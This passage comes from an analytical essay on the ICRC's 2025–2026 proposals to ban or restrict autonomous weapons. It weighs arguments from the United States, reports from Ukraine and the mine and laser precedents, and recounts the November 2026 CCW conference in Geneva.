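The limit on targets goes beyond existing law, which lets armies attack a hotel while it houses troops, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The United States maintains that humanitarian law already provides the framework for these weapons. It submitted its draft articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were among the sponsors of a 2025 version, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The *Rolling text* would have states restrict the weapons to "military objects" but omits the words "by nature".

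The ICRC replies that lawful use against other targets would be "difficult, if not impossible". It also says that states have often restricted weapons whose use was not always unlawful. The second answer is better because in giving it the ICRC admits that the limit would be new law. The limit may hinder armies less than it seems to. An officer who wants to destroy the bridge can still aim an ordinary missile at it, because a person has chosen the target. The limit would mainly hinder armies fighting groups that travel in civilian pickup trucks, where the risk of hitting the wrong truck is also high.

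The United States objects to the ICRC's position on supervision, arguing that control over a weapon is different from judgement about using force. An operator who reflexively approves every strike has control but exercises little judgement. The ICRC similarly warned in 2021 that greater speed and scale would leave operators less able to deliberate. It still wants an off switch, because the law requires commanders to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The paper says the law may also require a commander to use a different available weapon if it would allow a person to intervene or allow time to warn civilians.

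The words "as far as feasible" allow a large exception here. One of the main attractions of autonomy is that a drone can continue its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator, and at that point nobody can switch it off.

### What changed after 2021

The ICRC proposed both bans in its position of 12 May 2021, which favoured binding rules. It had called for limits since 2015 but had left open whether they should be law, policy or shared practice.

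The 2025 paper kept the ICRC's 2021 bans and tightened the limits. In 2021, limiting targets to military objectives by nature and limiting use to places without civilians were only examples of possible limits, each introduced by "such as", but the 2025 paper makes both requirements. It also specifies when an attack begins, adds the argument about denying quarter, and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation where supervision is not feasible. A later version of the paper added an executive summary and editorial changes.

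### Are machines more precise than soldiers?

The most serious humanitarian objection to these rules is that they could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States argues that new bans might hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. It points out that automatic defences hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

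The ICRC answered in 2021 that the proper comparison is between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who don't. It concluded that autonomy makes attacks less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit, and that armies can use better guidance without giving up the choice of target.

According to the ICRC's paraphrase of her remarks on the Beijing panel of 3 July 2026, Hinds cautioned against assuming that unmanned systems are more precise. She said that drones with heavy explosives continue to cause severe civilian harm in populated areas, and that increasing autonomy makes it harder to ensure distinction, proportionality and effective legal review. Her remarks covered remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. Two years earlier, she told Swissinfo that people had once made similar claims that chemical weapons and drones would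 make warfare more humane.

Her point about explosives is good. A drone may hit the right window and still kill the family next door, or it may accurately hit the wrong truck. But the ICRC goes too far in saying that autonomy always weakens precision. If jamming rules out a piloted drone, the alternative may be an artillery barrage, and an autonomous drone searching one empty field for tanks could well do less harm than that. Neither the American submission nor the ICRC's papers compare civilian casualties from the two kinds of weapon, so the general question remains open.

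### What armies are doing now

The ICRC says its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is "grounded in present practice", in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. In May 2024, Hinds said that armed forces still piloted or oversaw their weapons remotely, which supported that claim.

Reporting from Ukraine mostly supports it too, though one case is less clear. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the think tank CSIS, describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to engage. However, The Decoder summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine routinely uses swarms in which a person marks the area to attack and the drones coordinate which of them will strike and when. Whether such a swarm is an autonomous weapon depends on whether the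 person chooses a specific target, such as a bunker, or only a wide area, such as a square kilometre of woodland.

A more direct challenge came on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human input. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such systems.

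AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no video or connection to the drones, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". By his description, nothing would have stopped the drones from attacking a wounded or surrendering soldier.

If he is right, the test took place at about the time Hinds gave her assessment, and the ICRC could no longer say, as it did in 2021, that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use other than landmines. Hinds could still be right about what armies generally did, because this was one trial, which he says his company has not repeated.

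## Whether a new treaty is needed, and how far states have got

In her May 2024 interview with Swissinfo, Hinds said humanitarian law applies to every weapon, "so in that sense there is no regulatory gap". In the same answer, she said the ICRC saw an urgent need for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It is not obvious why states need new rules if existing law already covers these weapons.

Hinds's case for a treaty is mostly that new rules would give "further clarity and guidance" on what existing law prohibits. She said that developers, as well as armies, need this guidance. In a roughly similar way, countries that already ban all dangerous driving still set speed limits because drivers disagree about what is dangerous.

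In their October 2023 *Joint call*, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president warned that without a specific agreement states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". The United States and the ICRC, for example, disagree about when a commander may use a weapon with a known error rate.

But the ICRC wants to add new limits as well as clarify the law. Its proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature would forbid some attacks that are lawful today. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a text that does not "merely restate" existing law. Hinds's answer understates this part of the proposal, which a government could reject even if it agrees that the law needs clarifying.

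### What national legal reviews can settle

Opponents of a treaty often point to national legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers look at the test results and how the army expects to use the weapon, and can then approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

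Suppose two armies buy the same truck-hunting drone. One army's lawyers approve it only for empty desert, while the other's approve it for a main road, reasoning that commanders can weigh the risk to civilian trucks before each attack. Both reviews may be careful and sincere, but civilians on the road face more danger under the second. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not oblige the second army to adopt the first one's conditions or to publish its own. The United States has not joined the Protocol, although it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

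Such differences also affect manufacturers. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that common rules would save developers from costly redesigns.

Software makes weapon reviews harder. In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if a change to it affects how it selects or strikes targets. A manufacturer that retrains its recognition software every month could therefore trigger twelve reviews a year.

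The ICRC also says that rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it proposes. Opponents of a new treaty can therefore reply that states should improve their reviews instead. That reply is good when applied to unpredictable weapons, because a competent reviewer should reject them on any reading of the law. It is weaker where governments disagree about what the law requires, because each reviewer applies their own government's reading.

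### Mines and blinding lasers

The ICRC's closest precedent is the treaty law on landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricted the use of mines. The CCW is the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. States soon judged the protocol too weak, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay active. Most states still thought these measures left civilians in too much danger, and in 1997 they adopted a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

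That treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC proposes a similar split for autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that target people and restrictions on those that target objects. In its August 2026 working paper, it borrows wording from the mine ban, proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

The comparison is weaker on how long the weapons stay dangerous, because a mine can lie in a field for decades after the army has left, while most drones run out of power within hours. Much of the case against mines came from the farmers and children they maimed long after the fighting, and surgeons could count those victims. Nobody has a comparable record of victims for autonomous weapons. A mine also cannot distinguish a child from a soldier, whereas a drone's sensors can make some distinctions, though unreliably.

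The mine ban has also lost support. The ICRC credits it with a vast fall in the number of victims, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty since 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Autonomous drones are probably harder to give up than mines were, because their military value is still growing.

States set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had fielded them. The ICRC counts this among the most successful disarmament agreements, partly because no army had to give up a weapon it was already using. But armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, according to the executive summary of the same position paper, so those weapons can no longer be banned before first use.

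The laser precedent fits the proposed ban on targeting people better. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. If the Ukrainian drone maker's account of the test near Chasiv Yar is right, such weapons had already been used this way two years earlier, although only in a trial.

Another difference is that a blinding laser is a distinct device, and the 1995 ban left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. An autonomous drone that attacks tanks may need only a new target profile to attack people. An inspector could examine the drone without learning which profile it will carry later, and the wreckage after a strike may not show whether a person chose the target. A ban would still make it harder to advertise such weapons, train troops to use them or sell them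 openly, but violations would be much easier to hide than with lasers.

### The case against a treaty

The United States maintains that humanitarian law already provides the framework for these weapons and largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). It also warns against hasty judgements about future technology, which is a reasonable concern because treaties are hard to amend. But this is a weak objection to a rule that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, because that rule would make sense however good the sensors became.

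Russia has long held a similar position in the Geneva talks, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that states do not need to adapt it for autonomous weapons.

Some governments prefer voluntary rules, which they can agree on faster than a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a set of "Principles and Good Practices" that the United States proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and dozens of states endorsed it within the year. But Russia and China did not endorse the declaration, and a voluntary text does little to settle a disagreement about what the law requires.

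The other objection is that a treaty restrains only the states that join and comply with it. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty, arguing that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. The same concern applies to autonomous weapons. If jamming grounds an army's piloted drones, and a treaty stops it from sending autonomous ones against enemy troops in pickup trucks, the army may lose territory to an enemy that has accepted no such limit.

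This argument is a serious objection to limits that would put an army at a real military disadvantage, such as the restriction on targets, but it is a weak reason to keep unpredictable weapons, which might attack the army that launched them. The same reasoning would also excuse armies from the rest of humanitarian law when their enemies break it, and the law does not allow that.

### From the 2023 appeal to August 2026

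On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty and to conclude it by 2026. Soon afterwards, 164 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC cited that vote when it told the UN expert group in Geneva that it was optimistic about the momentum towards binding rules.

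Hinds took the same position in May 2024, when she said on behalf of the ICRC that a clear majority of states favoured binding rules and that "we're optimistic that this momentum can produce an effective treaty by 2026". She was right about the majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block rules that all the others want.

By August 2026 the original deadline could no longer be met. When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, they asked states to decide, at the CCW's Review Conference in November, to start negotiating. In its working paper, the ICRC envisaged negotiations in 2027.

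The ICRC wrote that paper in response to the expert group's draft report, which it called a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It wanted states to keep the draft's definition of autonomous weapons, its detailed measures on human judgement and control, and its ban on using these weapons where the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects. It also supported requirements for realistic testing and for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

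The draft lacked two of the ICRC's main demands:

- **People:** it contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
- **Objects:** it did not limit the weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC said that earlier drafts had included this limit, although the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS omitted the words "by nature".

The ICRC warned that these omissions significantly undermined the text, and proposed wording for both. Its reasons for the ban on targeting people also extended beyond the battlefield. Armed groups or criminals might get hold of such weapons, and police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows officers to use force only as a last resort.

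Accepting an incomplete draft was a reasonable risk, because the ICRC could press for its additions once negotiations began, though they might not begin. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to the AFP news agency report in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The November 2026 conference

The states that wanted a treaty went to Geneva with detailed plans. According to the Guardian report summarised by Bot Mutiny, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. Ireland also joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in pressing for a treaty within a year. Russia,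 the United States and Israel were among the states that opposed any timetable for a binding instrument.

The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but ran until just before five o'clock the next morning, according to a later Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

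The most detailed account of the last night is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a call for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified that it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that he lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

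Løvold describes both Russia and the United States as weakening earlier drafts but names only Russia as holding out at the end, so his account does not quite support his headline, which blames them equally. The Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

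The result is slightly better than an extension of the old talks. The expert group's previous task, as its chair restated at its final session (UN, 2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". Its new task is to draft the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but conceded that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. The parties left open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and any one of them can block it.

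The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and renewed its call for one.

### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists have cited several counts of support, and the numbers fall as the commitment becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the largest count, from a General Assembly committee vote in autumn 2026. These resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for one without wanting a treaty. The United States supported the 2023 resolution while opposing binding rules. That year 164 states voted in favour, so three years of campaigning have not visibly widened this kind of support.

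The number of states that want binding law is smaller. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the midpoint of the Review Conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Brussels Times, drawing on the Belga news agency, similarly reported that nearly 100 countries had backed binding negotiations (*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). This count is the better measure of support for a treaty, but it does not show how many of those states accept the ICRC's specific limits. In the campaign's 2024 count, far fewer states supported the ban on weapons that target people than supported regulation in general.

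One state can block a decision under the CCW even if 98 others support it, but those states could negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of the mine ban did this after the 1996 protocol disappointed them, and they had a treaty the following year. Løvold argues that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate outside the CCW too. They could then adopt stricter rules without Russian or American consent, though Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join. The mine ban reduced casualties even though neither country joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do less without them, because they are among the leading developers.
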